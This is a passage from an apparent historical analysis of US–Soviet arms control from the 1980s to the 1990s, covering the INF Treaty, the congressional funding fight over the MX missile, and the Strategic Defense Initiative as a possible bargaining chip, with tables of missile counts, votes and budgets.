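Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on terms at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the summit failed because Gorbachev tied them to limits on American missile defence. On 28 February 1987 he dropped that condition and offered a separate treaty.

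In April 1987 Gorbachev also suggested eliminating shorter-range missiles, which could hit some of the same targets. The Soviets had deployed 387 of these and the United States none. West Germany had 72 older Pershing missiles with American warheads, and the Soviets wanted those warheads included in the deal. Washington refused to negotiate about an ally's missiles. In August Kohl resolved the dispute by promising that West Germany would scrap them once the two superpowers had destroyed theirs.

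Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, both nuclear and conventional, and the United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy them. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. The Soviet figures below come from the Federation of American Scientists, which hosts an official history of the American inspections.

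| Country | Missile | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Pershing II | 234 |
| | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| | Pershing IA (shorter range) | 169 |
| | **Total** | **846** |
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 |
| | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 |
| | Cruise missile, tested but not deployed | 80 |
| | SS-12 and SS-23 (shorter range) | 957 |
| | **Total** | **1,846** |

Sources differ on the Soviet total because the two sides updated their data. Richter shows in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the November 1987 lists included 1,752 Soviet missiles, which is probably where Woolf's figure of about 1,750 comes from. Adding 84 cruise missiles that had been tested but not deployed gives 1,836. The 1,846 in the table is the number the Soviets destroyed.

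Moscow gave up more than twice as many missiles as Washington, and the gap in warheads was wider. The SS-20s alone could have carried 1,962 warheads, while the American Pershing IIs and cruise missiles could have carried 677. The treaty let both sides remove and keep the warheads before destroying the missiles.

### Did deployment produce the treaty?

Cooper argues that the deployment did much to bring about the INF Treaty, though he admits that causes are hard to establish. The Soviets thought NATO would give way, walked out of the talks when it didn't, and came back once they saw that walking out had not stopped the deployment. His interviewees, who worked on the issue in the US government, are firm that the deployment mattered. One called the deployments "absolutely essential". Another, on the National Security Council staff, remembered that the Soviets became serious in 1985 "even before"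 Gorbachev took over.

In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) describes the INF Treaty as part of a longer American strategy of arms racing where the United States was strong and using agreements to restrict the Soviets where they were strong. Deploying the new missiles was the arms-racing part of that strategy. The treaty then banned only land-based missiles, leaving the United States free to build cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, where it had the advantage.

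Woolf replies that the first effect of deployment was to end the talks. She thinks the missiles would probably not have been enough without a change of leadership in Moscow. Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet Union and reduce the cost of the arms race, and she concludes that these aims mattered at least as much as the missiles.

Her point about the walkout is weaker than it looks, because Moscow agreed to return to talks two months before Gorbachev took office. The arrival of the missiles may have changed its mind, but so may Reagan's missile-defence plan, announced in March 1983, which Moscow badly wanted to discuss. The January 1985 agreement to resume talks covered both subjects, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

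In November 1987 the United States had deployed 309 of its 464 planned cruise missiles, and none in the Netherlands, so Cooper is also wrong to say that the Soviets returned to the talks as the deployments were nearing completion. Moscow was bargaining over planned missiles as well as those already in place, which may have strengthened the American position.

Soviet evidence suggests that the fear of Pershing II was real. Savranskaya and Blanton report that Soviet officials saw it as a weapon for killing the country's leaders before they could respond, and that Gorbachev, preparing for a summit, called it "a gun pressed to our temple". American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy for this. Moscow is about 2,000 kilometres from the bases in West Germany, a little beyond the missile's official range, but the Soviets did not believe the American figures. The fear mattered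 in bargaining whether or not it was justified.

The same documents also support Woolf. In 1985 the Soviet General Staff secretly drafted a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and Gorbachev's January 1986 offer was its first stage. The generals wanted nuclear weapons out of Europe because their studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that troops expected to advance 150 kilometres a day could not manage 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most would die of radiation. Removing the weapons would also have left the Warsaw Pact with its conventional advantage. So giving up the SS-20 was a smaller sacrifice for Moscow than the Americans assumed.

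Gorbachev conceded more than the generals had intended. He gave up the SS-23, one of their newest missiles, which by Soviet figures had too short a range for the treaty to cover. Anatoly Chernyaev, who soon became his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race "at all costs". Dobrynin later wrote that Reagan's toughness had backfired before 1985 by making the Soviets harden their position.

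None of this evidence is decisive. Savranskaya and Blanton note that the General Staff's archives are still closed, so much of the Soviet account comes from memoirs and interviews. Cooper relies on American officials who were praising a policy they had helped carry out.

The record of offers is probably a better guide. Until November 1983 Moscow insisted on no American missiles at all and tried to keep some of its own. By autumn 1985, with missiles in four countries, it was prepared to accept some American cruise missiles, though apparently still no Pershings. The deployment may explain that change. Removing every Soviet missile from Europe, and then destroying them worldwide, was a much bigger step, which Moscow took only under Gorbachev. Without him, the deployment might have led to an agreement with equal ceilings, much like what NATO had asked for in 1979. Gorbachev might have cut the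 SS-20 force even if NATO had deployed nothing, since he announced large unilateral troop cuts in December 1988, but he would have had less reason to accept inspections and a permanent ban.

### What made these missiles tradable

By 1985 Moscow no longer had to guess whether the missiles would be deployed. While they were only planned, protests and elections could lower q, the trade model's probability that a weapon survives without a deal. Deployment raised q close to 1, and from then on waiting would probably only bring more missiles.

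The trade was also easy to define. Each side had land-based missiles of similar range aimed at the other's territory or allies, so negotiators did not have to decide how many bombers should count as equal to one submarine. Setting the limit at zero avoided the argument about British and French forces, because with none of these missiles, the two countries would be equal regardless of what their allies had.

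The governments that hosted the missiles had faced huge demonstrations, and they could justify the deployment at home more easily by saying they would rather not need it. These political difficulties kept V, the value of the missiles to their owner, lower than it might have been. Allied interest had made cruise missiles harder to trade in the disputes of the 1970s, but this time the allies were asking for a trade. The United States could also give up the land-based missiles because it kept similar ones at sea and on aircraft.

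On-site inspections solved the verification problem that had defeated earlier proposals. Moscow had refused foreign inspectors in 1970, and in SALT II neither side could tell one kind of cruise missile from another by satellite. A total ban on land-based missiles of this range made verification simpler, because finding even one would establish a violation. Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections in principle at Reykjavik. American teams eventually carried out more than 400 inspections, and Soviet teams more than 230. Each side could also keep inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile.

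Some people in the West opposed the trade. General Bernard Rogers, NATO's military commander until 1987, thought the missiles were needed regardless of what happened to the SS-20. In April 1987 Nixon and Kissinger warned in a joint newspaper article against removing them while the Soviets kept their larger conventional forces. NATO had given the same reasons for deploying them in 1979, and after another decade in service the missiles might well have become entrenched. But Washington had publicly proposed zero such missiles on both sides since 1981. Weinberger had been sure the Soviets would refuse the offer, but once they accepted, Washington could hardly back out.

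## The MX missile and conditional funding, 1979–1993

While NATO was deploying its new missiles in Europe, the Reagan administration was asking Congress to pay for the MX, a land-based intercontinental missile with ten warheads that Reagan renamed the Peacekeeper. The administration said producing it would help persuade Moscow to reduce its own large missiles. Many members doubted this, so Congress released the money in instalments and attached conditions, several of them about the American position in the arms talks.

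### A missile without a safe base

Planners wanted the MX because the Soviets had more large, accurate missiles. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel Reagan appointed, counted nearly 1,400 Soviet ICBMs with over 5,000 warheads, against 1,047 American ones with about 2,150. It thought the Soviets could probably destroy almost all the American silos with part of their force, and that the United States could not do the same to Soviet silos with its whole force. The MX would be accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and command bunkers.

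The new missile also had to survive a Soviet attack, and nobody found a way to protect it that Congress would accept. In 1979 President Carter chose to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada, so that the Soviets could not tell which ones held them. At one warhead per shelter, the Soviets would have needed 4,600 warheads to destroy 2,000 American ones. But they could have put more, smaller warheads on their existing missiles, so the plan depended on a treaty that limited Soviet warheads. Many local people also opposed the plan because it needed so much land.

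In 1981 Reagan dropped the shelters and proposed putting the first missiles in reinforced existing silos until he had a better plan. That December the Senate voted 90–4 for a mobile and deceptive system instead, as UPI (1981) reported.

Reagan's next plan, nicknamed Dense Pack, was to put 100 silos about 1,500 feet apart in roughly seven square miles. The first warhead to explode would destroy or deflect others close behind it. The Soviets would therefore have to spread their attack over hours, and the surviving missiles could fire in between. In the *President's Report on Continuing the Acquisition of the Peacekeeper (MX) Missile* (1985), the White House still rated the idea highly but admitted that the Soviets might pin the missiles down by exploding a warhead overhead every 30 to 60 seconds. In December 1982 Congress refused to pay for production and held back some development money until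 Reagan proposed another basing plan.

### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan asked the Scowcroft Commission, chaired by Ford's former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, to review the future of American ICBMs and recommend a base for the MX. The members and senior counselors came from both parties, and several had argued over earlier bargaining chips, including Kissinger, Laird, Schlesinger, Rumsfeld and Harold Brown.

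Steven Miller, of what is now Harvard's Belfer Center, estimated that at least 30 representatives would have to change sides for Reagan to get the MX.

The commission reported on 6 April and was unanimous. It recommended three steps and insisted that none would work alone:

- Put 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.
- Design a small missile with one warhead, which could be ready in the early 1990s.
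- Negotiate limits on warheads instead of on missiles and launchers.

The last two steps complemented each other, because a limit on missiles encourages each side to put as many warheads as possible on each one, while a limit on warheads would let both sides move to single-warhead missiles, which are poor targets.

The commission argued that the MX could go in existing silos, despite the problem that had defeated every earlier plan, because the Soviets could not easily destroy the silos and the American bombers in the same attack. If the Soviets launched everything at once, missiles from submarines near the American coast would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before ICBMs reached the silos, and the United States could launch its own ICBMs after the first explosions. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, most of the alert bombers would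 already have taken off.

This argument applied better to American forces as a whole than to the MX. If two warheads have a 96% chance of destroying a silo, as in the earlier MIRV example, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy about 960 of the MX force's 1,000 warheads. A president who expected such an attack would have had a strong reason to fire first.

The commission relied heavily on the arms talks to justify going ahead anyway. It said that expecting a satisfactory agreement on Soviet ICBMs would be "illusory" if Washington cancelled the only new ICBM it could deploy that decade. It cited the ABM Treaty as a precedent, which it thought had come about only because the United States kept its own program going. That claim is too strong, because Moscow had offered an agreement limiting only missile defences in 1970. The commission also thought that cancellation would show a lack of will, after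 four presidents had stressed the missile's importance and the government had spent over $5 billion on it.

Brown added that a promise to build the small missile instead would not be believable, because the Soviets could reasonably expect environmental, budget or political objections to stop that one too.

The commission did not say which Soviet concession would be enough to stop the MX. It wanted the missile for several reasons besides bargaining, such as replacing the ageing Titan force. It also said the United States should reconsider the limit of 100 MX missiles if Moscow refused to negotiate and built more missiles.

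### The bargain with moderates

Reagan accepted the recommendations on 19 April 1983. Ten days later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he received terms from Republican senators William Cohen and Charles Percy and Democratic senator Sam Nunn. They wanted him to rewrite his START proposal along the commission's lines, start work on the small missile, and propose a "build-down", in which each country would remove two warheads for every new one it deployed.

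In the House, Les Aspin, Norman Dicks and Albert Gore led a group of Democrats who obtained a written promise from Reagan to seek arms control seriously. In May both houses released the money they had withheld. On 26 May a group of 18 Republican senators warned Reagan that their votes did not commit them to deploying 100 missiles, according to press clippings in the Reagan Library (2024). As a vote on production approached, Aspin argued that if Democrats approved the missile, Reagan would have to get an agreement and they could "hold him accountable" if he didn't.

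In June Senator Claiborne Pell asked the administration when it would give up the MX. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, replied that the United States would go ahead with the missile unless the Soviets gave up their medium and heavy ICBMs, of which they had 818. Nunn said this made the MX "indeed a bargaining chip" and that the only question left was what the Soviets would have to give up in exchange.

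The demand went far beyond the American proposal in Geneva, which Moscow already considered unfair and which would have let the Soviets keep 210 of these missiles. The heaviest of them, the SS-18s, could carry about 3,000 warheads, three times as many as the planned MX force. Officials said Adelman's wording was untidy and he had not meant every missile. One still thought Soviet acceptance was "just not in the cards", and another said the letter was not a signal to Moscow. Cohen announced that he would stop voting for the MX so the build-down would not become "a meaningless link in the process of procuring the MX missile".

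In a September letter to Scowcroft, also held by the Reagan Library, the three senators proposed a stricter version. It would have cut ballistic missile warheads from 8,000–9,000 on each side to about 5,000, and the overall destructive capacity of missiles and bombers by about half. It would also have penalised large missiles, for example by requiring a country to destroy three warheads for each new one on a MIRVed ICBM. Under that rule, deploying 100 MXs would have required the United States to destroy 3,000 older warheads. It might have discouraged deployment of the missile its sponsors were voting to build, but it would also have applied to new Soviet missiles. Reagan added a form of build-down to the American proposal in October, and the Soviets left the talks two months later without accepting it.

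With the talks suspended, Reagan argued in 1984 that the MX would bring the Soviets back. Two Democrats answered that the missile had not kept the Soviets from leaving. According to a report in Papers Past, they thought the MX had never been an issue in Geneva, where Moscow cared more about Pershing II and cruise missiles. In May the House came within six votes of removing the production money. That autumn Congress provided $1.5 billion for 21 more missiles but required two further votes in each house before the administration could spend it.

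### The votes of 1985

The administration scheduled the first of these votes for 19 March 1985, a week after new talks opened in Geneva. Reagan told members that their decision could determine whether the talks succeeded, and he brought his chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, home to lobby them. Senator Alan Cranston, an opponent, thought the timing changed more votes than Reagan's personal appeals did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Resorts to Soft Sell, Wins Pivotal Support*. Senator Bob Packwood, undecided until the end, said Kampelman had largely persuaded him. In the Los Angeles Times' *MX Wins Again in Senate* (1985), House Speaker Tip O'Neill conceded that many members now believed the country needed the missile, at least as a bargaining chip.

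The table lists the main votes. The tallies come from Voteview's roll calls and from press reports.

| Date | House or Senate | Question | For–against | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1983 | House | Release development and test money | 239–186 | Reagan Library |
| 20 July 1983 | House | Start production | 220–207 | Reagan Library |
| 16 May 1984 | House | Remove production money | 212–218 | Voteview |
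| 19 March 1985 | Senate | Release $1.5 billion for 21 missiles | 55–45 | Los Angeles Times |
| 26 March 1985 | House | The same | 219–213 | Voteview |
| 28 March 1985 | House | The same, final vote | 217–210 | Los Angeles Times |
| 21 May 1985 | Senate | End production | 42–56 | Voteview |
| 23 May 1985 | Senate | Limit deployment to 50 | 78–20 | Voteview |
| 18 June 1985 | House | Limit deployment to 40 | 233–184 | Voteview |
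| 30 October 1985 | House | Remove money for 12 missiles | 210–214 | Voteview |

Reagan won all four votes in March but had lost support by the summer. Nunn proposed the limit of 50 missiles because he wanted the money for the stealth bomber and an advanced cruise missile, which he considered much more important. An officer told the Los Angeles Times that voters cared more about the budget deficit than about new missiles (*Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?*). Congress decided to allow no more than 50 unless it approved a better base than the existing silos.

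### What the conditions achieved

Conditional funding can work as a commitment device, an arrangement that makes a promise harder to break. Once the missiles were in their silos, moderates would have had little influence over Reagan's negotiating position. Because they funded only a few at a time, they could stop if he broke his word. They got a good deal for their votes, since Reagan changed his START proposal, began developing the small missile and ended up with half the MXs he had asked for.

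However, all of these concessions came from the White House. To influence Moscow, the conditions needed to make the missile's future depend on what the Soviets did, but they mostly made it depend on Reagan's behaviour or the budget.

In June 1985 Representative William Dickinson proposed stopping at 50 missiles and letting Congress decide about more according to whether the Soviets were negotiating in good faith. This was closer to a bargaining chip, but Moscow might have kept the number at 50 just by continuing to talk. The House preferred an unconditional limit of 40.

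The instalments also made the MX harder to stop. The absence of talks was a reason to continue in 1984, and so was their return in 1985. The White House argued in its 1985 report that the Soviets would have no reason to negotiate seriously if they could expect Congress to cancel weapons for nothing. That concern is reasonable, but it applies equally to any weapon in any year, so it doesn't help decide when to stop. The report also noted that the new money would take the program past half of its total funding, which meant that cancelling it at the next instalment would save less.

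The commission's package similarly required members who mainly wanted the small missile or a treaty to keep supporting the MX. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* warned that removing any part would break up the coalition and probably end the whole modernisation program. In *The Politics of Saving the MX*, Miller doubted that these members would get the small missile or a treaty, because the Pentagon had little enthusiasm for the first and the second depended on the Soviets. He thought the commission's only concrete recommendation was to put 100 MXs in silos. He was right about the small missile, which President George H. W. Bush cancelled in 1992.

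The limit of 50 missiles left the United States little to trade. In the trade model, q was close to 1 for the first 50 missiles and close to zero for the rest. Moscow had no reason to make concessions for missiles that Congress had already stopped, and Reagan did not intend to give up the first 50.

### START II and the end of the MX

The first MXs went into silos in Wyoming in late 1986. The Air Force also planned to put 50 missiles on trains that would leave their bases in a crisis, but Bush cancelled that plan in 1991. START I, signed that July, did not stop the MX.

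In January 1993 Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed START II. It would have limited each country to 3,000–3,500 warheads and banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including the American MX and the Russian SS-18 and SS-24. The ban would have been easier for the United States because it could keep up to 1,750 warheads on submarines, including those on the accurate Trident II, which could do much of what the MX could. Russia relied more on its land-based missiles and was too short of money to replace them easily.

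START II never took effect. Woolf describes growing Russian resentment over its terms, NATO's enlargement and the war in Kosovo. Russia abandoned the treaty in 2002, when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The United States finished retiring the MX anyway in September 2005, while Russia kept its SS-18s and developed a new ten-warhead missile to replace them.

### Was the MX ever a chip?

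Woolf concludes that the MX never really served as a bargaining chip. She finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to cancel it and argues that nobody debating it in 1983 could have foreseen START II. Adelman's letter is consistent with her conclusion, because the administration set terms for giving up the missile that its own officials did not expect Moscow to accept.

However, the Soviets eventually reduced the missiles the MX was supposed to counter. START I limited each side to 1,540 warheads on heavy ICBMs, which required the Soviets to halve their SS-18 force. Maurer, whom Woolf cites, thinks that deploying the MX and Trident hastened that treaty. Woolf replies that the START talks made no progress while the defence budget was rising, took nine years in all, and slowed in their last years as negotiators worked out how to count the new American weapons.

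Moscow can't have accepted the cut to stop the MX, because Washington was not offering to stop it. But the missile may have helped secure the cut by threatening the silos that held the SS-18s. At two warheads per silo, 50 MXs could attack 250 of the 308 silos. That would have made the SS-18 less valuable to keep, though Gorbachev had other reasons to want reductions, as he did in the INF talks.

START II did trade away the MX, but by then Washington had little use for it. The United States had no mobile base for the missile and worried less about a Soviet first strike, and the Pentagon had lost interest. The value of the MX to its owner, V in the trade model, had fallen far enough for a deal. The members of Congress who voted for the missile in 1983 had wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union, which had dissolved by the time Bush and Yeltsin made the trade.

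## The Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–1993

In March 1983, two weeks before the Scowcroft Commission reported on the MX, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to stop Soviet missiles in flight. Moscow spent the next six years trying to limit the resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), by treaty. Reagan refused to give it up, and Moscow eventually signed the INF Treaty and START I without new limits on it, so any value SDI had as a bargaining chip did not come from trading it away.

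### What Reagan proposed

Reagan said in a speech that he wanted to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", a phrase that GAO (1993), the congressional auditor, repeated in its review of the program. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the START talks, reports that in the same speech he contrasted stability based on "offensive threat" with "a truly lasting stability" based on defences. A presidential directive set up the program in January 1984. About a year later, the Department of Defense told Congress that SDI was research leading to "decisions on whether or not to implement a defensive strategy", so the government had not committed to building anything.

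Planners wanted several layers of defence, each attacking missiles at a different stage of flight. In the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, the engines burn brightly and all the warheads are still on board, so destroying one SS-18 would remove ten warheads. The missile then releases its warheads, which coast through space for about 20 minutes among decoys. In the last minute or so, short-range interceptors can attack the warheads inside the atmosphere, as Sprint would have done for Safeguard.

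Several layers of defense could in theory make up for weapons that often missed. The Heritage Foundation's *Why SDI Is No Bargaining Chip* (1985) put the Soviet strategic arsenal at 9,500 warheads. If three layers each stopped 80% of the warheads that reached them, 76 would get through. If each stopped only half, almost 1,200 would. This calculation assumes that a failure in one layer doesn't weaken the next, but an attacker who destroyed the satellites of the first layer would have left the other two with far more warheads to stop.

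The boost phase mattered most and was the hardest to reach. Soviet missiles were launched from deep inside the country, so the weapons had to be in orbit, and most of them would be elsewhere over the world when an attack began. If only one in ten was within range, the United States would need 1,000 satellites to have 100 available.

Scientists considered two kinds of weapon to destroy missiles. One was directed energy, meaning lasers and particle beams. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser that delivers a kilojoule to each square centimetre of a rising missile. If no energy were lost, it could do that across 2.5 square metres in one second. The most ambitious idea was to use a nuclear explosion in space to power X-ray lasers. The other was a small interceptor that would ram the missile. By the late 1980s the leading design was Brilliant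 Pebbles, thousands of small satellites that would each find and hit a target without instructions from the ground.

### Money and tests

The Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-12* gives the budget in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | President's request | Appropriation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
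| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 1992 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| **Total** | **39.7** | **29.5** |

Congress cut every SDI budget request but provided about three-quarters of the total requested. GAO's count of over $30 billion through 1993 probably includes spending from the first year. Soviet leaders could therefore expect the research to continue whatever they did, but had much less reason to expect Congress to pay for thousands of weapons in orbit.

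The program's tests showed that some of the parts might work. In June 1984, on the fourth attempt, an Army interceptor hit a mock warhead over the Pacific. Congressional auditors later found that the Army had heated the target and turned it sideways, which made it easier to detect. In September 1985 a powerful laser in New Mexico destroyed part of an old missile, but one standing on the ground nearby. A year later the program deliberately crashed two spacecraft into each other.

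The program never shot down a missile from orbit. The X-ray laser's early results turned out to depend partly on faulty measurements. In 1987 the American Physical Society concluded that it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to learn whether directed-energy weapons could be effective.

### A chip or a lever

Reagan regarded SDI as insurance, not as something to trade. He told Gorbachev that a "madman" somewhere might build new missiles even if both countries scrapped theirs, and he offered to share the defence with the Soviets. He also said he had promised the American people not to give it up.

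Some of Reagan's advisers hoped he would trade SDI away. Robert McFarlane, who helped prepare the 1983 speech and soon became national security adviser, later said he had wanted to exchange the program for deep cuts in Soviet missiles. The Heritage Foundation reported that by September 1985 Moscow was hinting at cuts of up to 50% and the State Department was urging the White House to make concessions on SDI's development. Chancellor Kohl of West Germany had also suggested that a trade might break the deadlock. The case for a deal was that the United States could not deploy a defence for many years anyway, so it could get real reductions by delaying something it did not yet have.

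The Heritage Foundation opposed any such deal. Half of the Soviet arsenal would still be 4,750 warheads, which it expected to become more accurate. It also thought a ban on research would be impossible to verify, because satellites cannot see into laboratories. It considered a ban on testing almost as bad, because technical doubts would grow until Congress was unwilling to pay for deployment. It pointed out that American spending on missile defence had fallen after the ABM Treaty. Above all, it wanted to replace deterrence based on mutual destruction, and thought no Soviet offer was worth giving up that chance.

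One proposal was to use SDI as a "lever" instead of a bargaining chip. But it is hard to see why Moscow would make concessions to stop a program that Washington had promised to continue. The lever could still work if the Soviets believed that a defence would make their missiles much less useful, because they would then lose less by giving them up. They would have to believe both that the defence would work and that they had no cheap way to beat it.

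### What Moscow feared

Moscow's usual objection to missile defence, that it might protect a country that struck first, applied to SDI too. Westwick thinks historians have overlooked another Soviet fear, that the United States might use SDI's satellites to attack targets on the ground. This was why Soviet officials called SDI "space-strike weapons". Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that it made no difference whether ballistic missiles or lasers carried out a disarming first strike, except that the lasers could do it almost instantly.

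Some American experts agreed that this was possible. In 1985 two analysts at R&D Associates, a defence think tank, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set a city on fire in minutes. In March 1986 physicists from a National Academy of Sciences committee told the State Department that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones.

Secretary of State Shultz had suggested that Washington might negotiate limits on space-strike weapons and keep SDI, but the physicists saw no need to. This may have been a missed chance. Washington would have given up little by promising not to attack the ground from space, since it had no plans to do so, and Moscow seemed to care a great deal about the issue. The obstacle would have been verification, since the same laser might be able to both intercept missiles and strike the ground. At Reykjavik that October,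 Reagan only assured Gorbachev that SDI was not meant for attacking the ground.

### From Geneva to Reykjavik

When Shultz and Gromyko agreed in January 1985 to resume talks, they said the two sides would resolve questions about space weapons, strategic weapons and intermediate-range missiles "in their interrelationship". Moscow took this to mean no cuts in missiles without limits on space weapons. Washington wanted to be able to sign each agreement separately. The two countries had reversed their positions since 1971, when Nixon and Kissinger refused to limit missile defences without a freeze on Soviet missiles.

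The Soviet conditions for cutting strategic weapons became steadily weaker:

| Date | What Moscow wanted on missile defence |
|---|---|
| Early 1985 | A ban on space weapons, including research |
| May 1986 | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for 15–20 years, and clearer rules on testing |
| October 1986 | No withdrawal for 10 years, and tests of space-based parts only in laboratories |
| April 1987 | No withdrawal, and limits on what each side could put into space |
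| September 1989 | Nothing new, but Moscow might leave START if Washington broke the ABM Treaty |

At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their strategic weapons. According to the State Department's memorandum of the last session, on 12 October 1986, both sides' drafts by then included a ten-year promise to stay in the ABM Treaty and a 50% cut in strategic weapons within five years. In the second five years, the Americans wanted to eliminate ballistic missiles, which would have left them their bombers and cruise missiles, while the Soviets wanted to eliminate all strategic weapons. When Gorbachev pressed the point, Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate every nuclear weapon. Gorbachev agreed, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

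At Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on whether to confine tests of space-based parts to laboratories, as the Soviet draft required. The American draft allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), a translation of the Soviet record, gives the same wording for the American draft. But the two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. It banned the development and testing of space-based systems, and in 1985 the Reagan administration had decided that this ban did not cover new technologies such as lasers. The administration said it would keep to the stricter reading for the time being, but Gorbachev had no guarantee that it would.

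The Americans argued among themselves during an hour's break. By Richard Perle's later account, he told Reagan that the Soviet wording would kill the program, while Shultz and Paul Nitze advised him to accept it. Reagan then apologised for the delay, saying Gorbachev knew the trouble Americans had getting along with each other.

Reagan said scientists eventually had to go outdoors to test what they had made in a laboratory. He asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour, because conservative critics at home were already attacking him and the Soviet terms would badly hurt him. Gorbachev replied that he would have understood a request to buy American grain, but that if he went home having allowed the United States to test space weapons while both sides scrapped their missiles, people would call him a "dummy". Reagan complained that they were failing over one word, and Gorbachev said it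 was a matter of principle.

Gorbachev asked why Reagan needed a defence if there would be no missiles left, and Reagan asked why Gorbachev should fear one. Reagan answered that a madman might someday build nuclear missiles. Part of Gorbachev's answer may have been a fear of attack from space, since lasers that could hit the ground would be more dangerous to a country without missiles to retaliate with.

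Ten years of confinement to the laboratory might not have set lasers back much. A Soviet commission under the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototype directed-energy weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Small interceptors were closer to ready for tests in space, so the limit would have delayed them more. The larger bargain might have collapsed in any case, because neither the US Joint Chiefs nor the NATO allies had agreed to give up ballistic missiles while the Soviets kept their larger conventional forces.

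The dispute over the word "laboratory" soon looked less fundamental. The CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* notes that on 29 October Roald Sagdeev, who ran the main Soviet space research institute, said some tests could take place in orbit because scientists considered manned space stations to be laboratories. According to the State Department, Velikhov later suggested to Nitze that the two sides set numerical thresholds for devices such as lasers and allow research below them. Soviet negotiators formally proposed something similar in April 1987. The Americans offered to show the Soviets some of their tests and facilities but refused to limit testing.

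### What the Soviet archives show

Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, uses the papers of Vitaly Kataev in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* Kataev is the party official whose account of the SS-20 came up earlier, and his papers include Soviet decisions on the programs meant to respond to SDI.

The Soviet Union first responded to SDI by copying it. Soviet weapons designers were more enthusiastic about Reagan's idea than the generals or politicians were, because it helped them get money. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programs, one for ground-based missile defences and one for weapons in space, but did not commit to deploying either. Most of the projects already existed, and the space program also took in nearly all the country's launchers and satellites, probably to strengthen their claim on the budget.

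The best-known project was Skif, an anti-satellite laser weapon that dated from 1976. The designers still had no suitable laser, so they hurried to launch an 80-ton test craft without one. By early 1987 the Soviet leadership was seeking limits on space weapons, so it cancelled the experiments that looked like weapon tests. The craft launched on 15 May 1987, turned the wrong way because of a guidance fault and fell into the Pacific. Work on its successor had stopped by September.

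The second response was cheaper. On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the leadership approved a set of them the following summer. Missiles could burn their engines for a shorter time, rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot, or carry more decoys. Engineers also studied replacing the SS-18's single second stage with eight, so that much earlier in the flight the defence would face eight targets instead of one. Other projects were for weapons that would attack the American satellites.

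Moscow deployed almost none of these countermeasures. They were contingency plans in case the arms talks failed or Washington left the ABM Treaty, and the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or Moscow's response to it, added substantially to Soviet military spending. The most expensive projects began before SDI, and most of the new ones never got beyond plans on paper.

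One surviving program had become a Soviet bargaining chip. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried to cancel an improved version of the old anti-satellite interceptor, hoping this would help in the talks. The industry replied that the country would need it to destroy American satellites, or as leverage in negotiations. The industry won, and the interceptor entered service in April 1991, but Russia retired it two years later.

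### How Moscow dropped its conditions

On 28 February 1987, Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement depend on limits to SDI. Many accounts give much of the credit to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident whom he had released from internal exile two months earlier. At a Moscow forum that February, with Gorbachev in the audience, Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on linking it to arms cuts. Westwick doubts that one man just back from exile could have changed the policy. Gorbachev had already asked his advisers in March 1986, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?"

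Podvig thinks the countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead with reductions. That fits their later decisions better than their first, which was to separate INF from SDI, because they approved the full set of countermeasures only afterwards. But some of the projects dated from 1984, and Soviet scientists had been saying for years that a defence would be easy to beat. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev told Reagan that he thought the Americans were wasting their money but could deploy the system if they wanted.

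Gorbachev still refused to sign START without an agreement on space weapons until September 1989, when he wrote to President Bush proposing to set that dispute aside. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who delivered the letter, confirmed that Moscow would sign START without such an agreement. In return, Gorbachev asked for talks on what the ABM Treaty allowed SDI to do, but the Americans refused. When the two countries signed START in July 1991, Moscow could only add a statement that it might withdraw from START if the United States left the ABM Treaty.

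### The other obstacles to START

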